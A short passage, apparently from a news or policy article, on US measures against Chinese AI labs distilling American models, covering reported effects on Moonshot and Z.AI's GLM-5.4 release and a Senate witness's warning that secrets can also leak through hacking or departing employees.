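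These accounts are anonymous, date from the first days of the rule, and don't concern DeepSeek. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of access, which had not yet happened. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Scarce computing may therefore also be pushing Chinese developers towards more efficient designs. Still, the delay at Z.AI is a larger effect than anyone has reported from the hearings, NSTM-4 or H.R. 8283, and the safeguards behind the delay came from the American companies themselves.

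Toner warned the Senate against focusing too narrowly on distillation, because American companies can also lose secrets through hacking or departing employees. Identity checks at a router cannot prevent those losses, and a company that moved security staff from guarding its training methods to reviewing customer accounts could lose more secrets than it protected.
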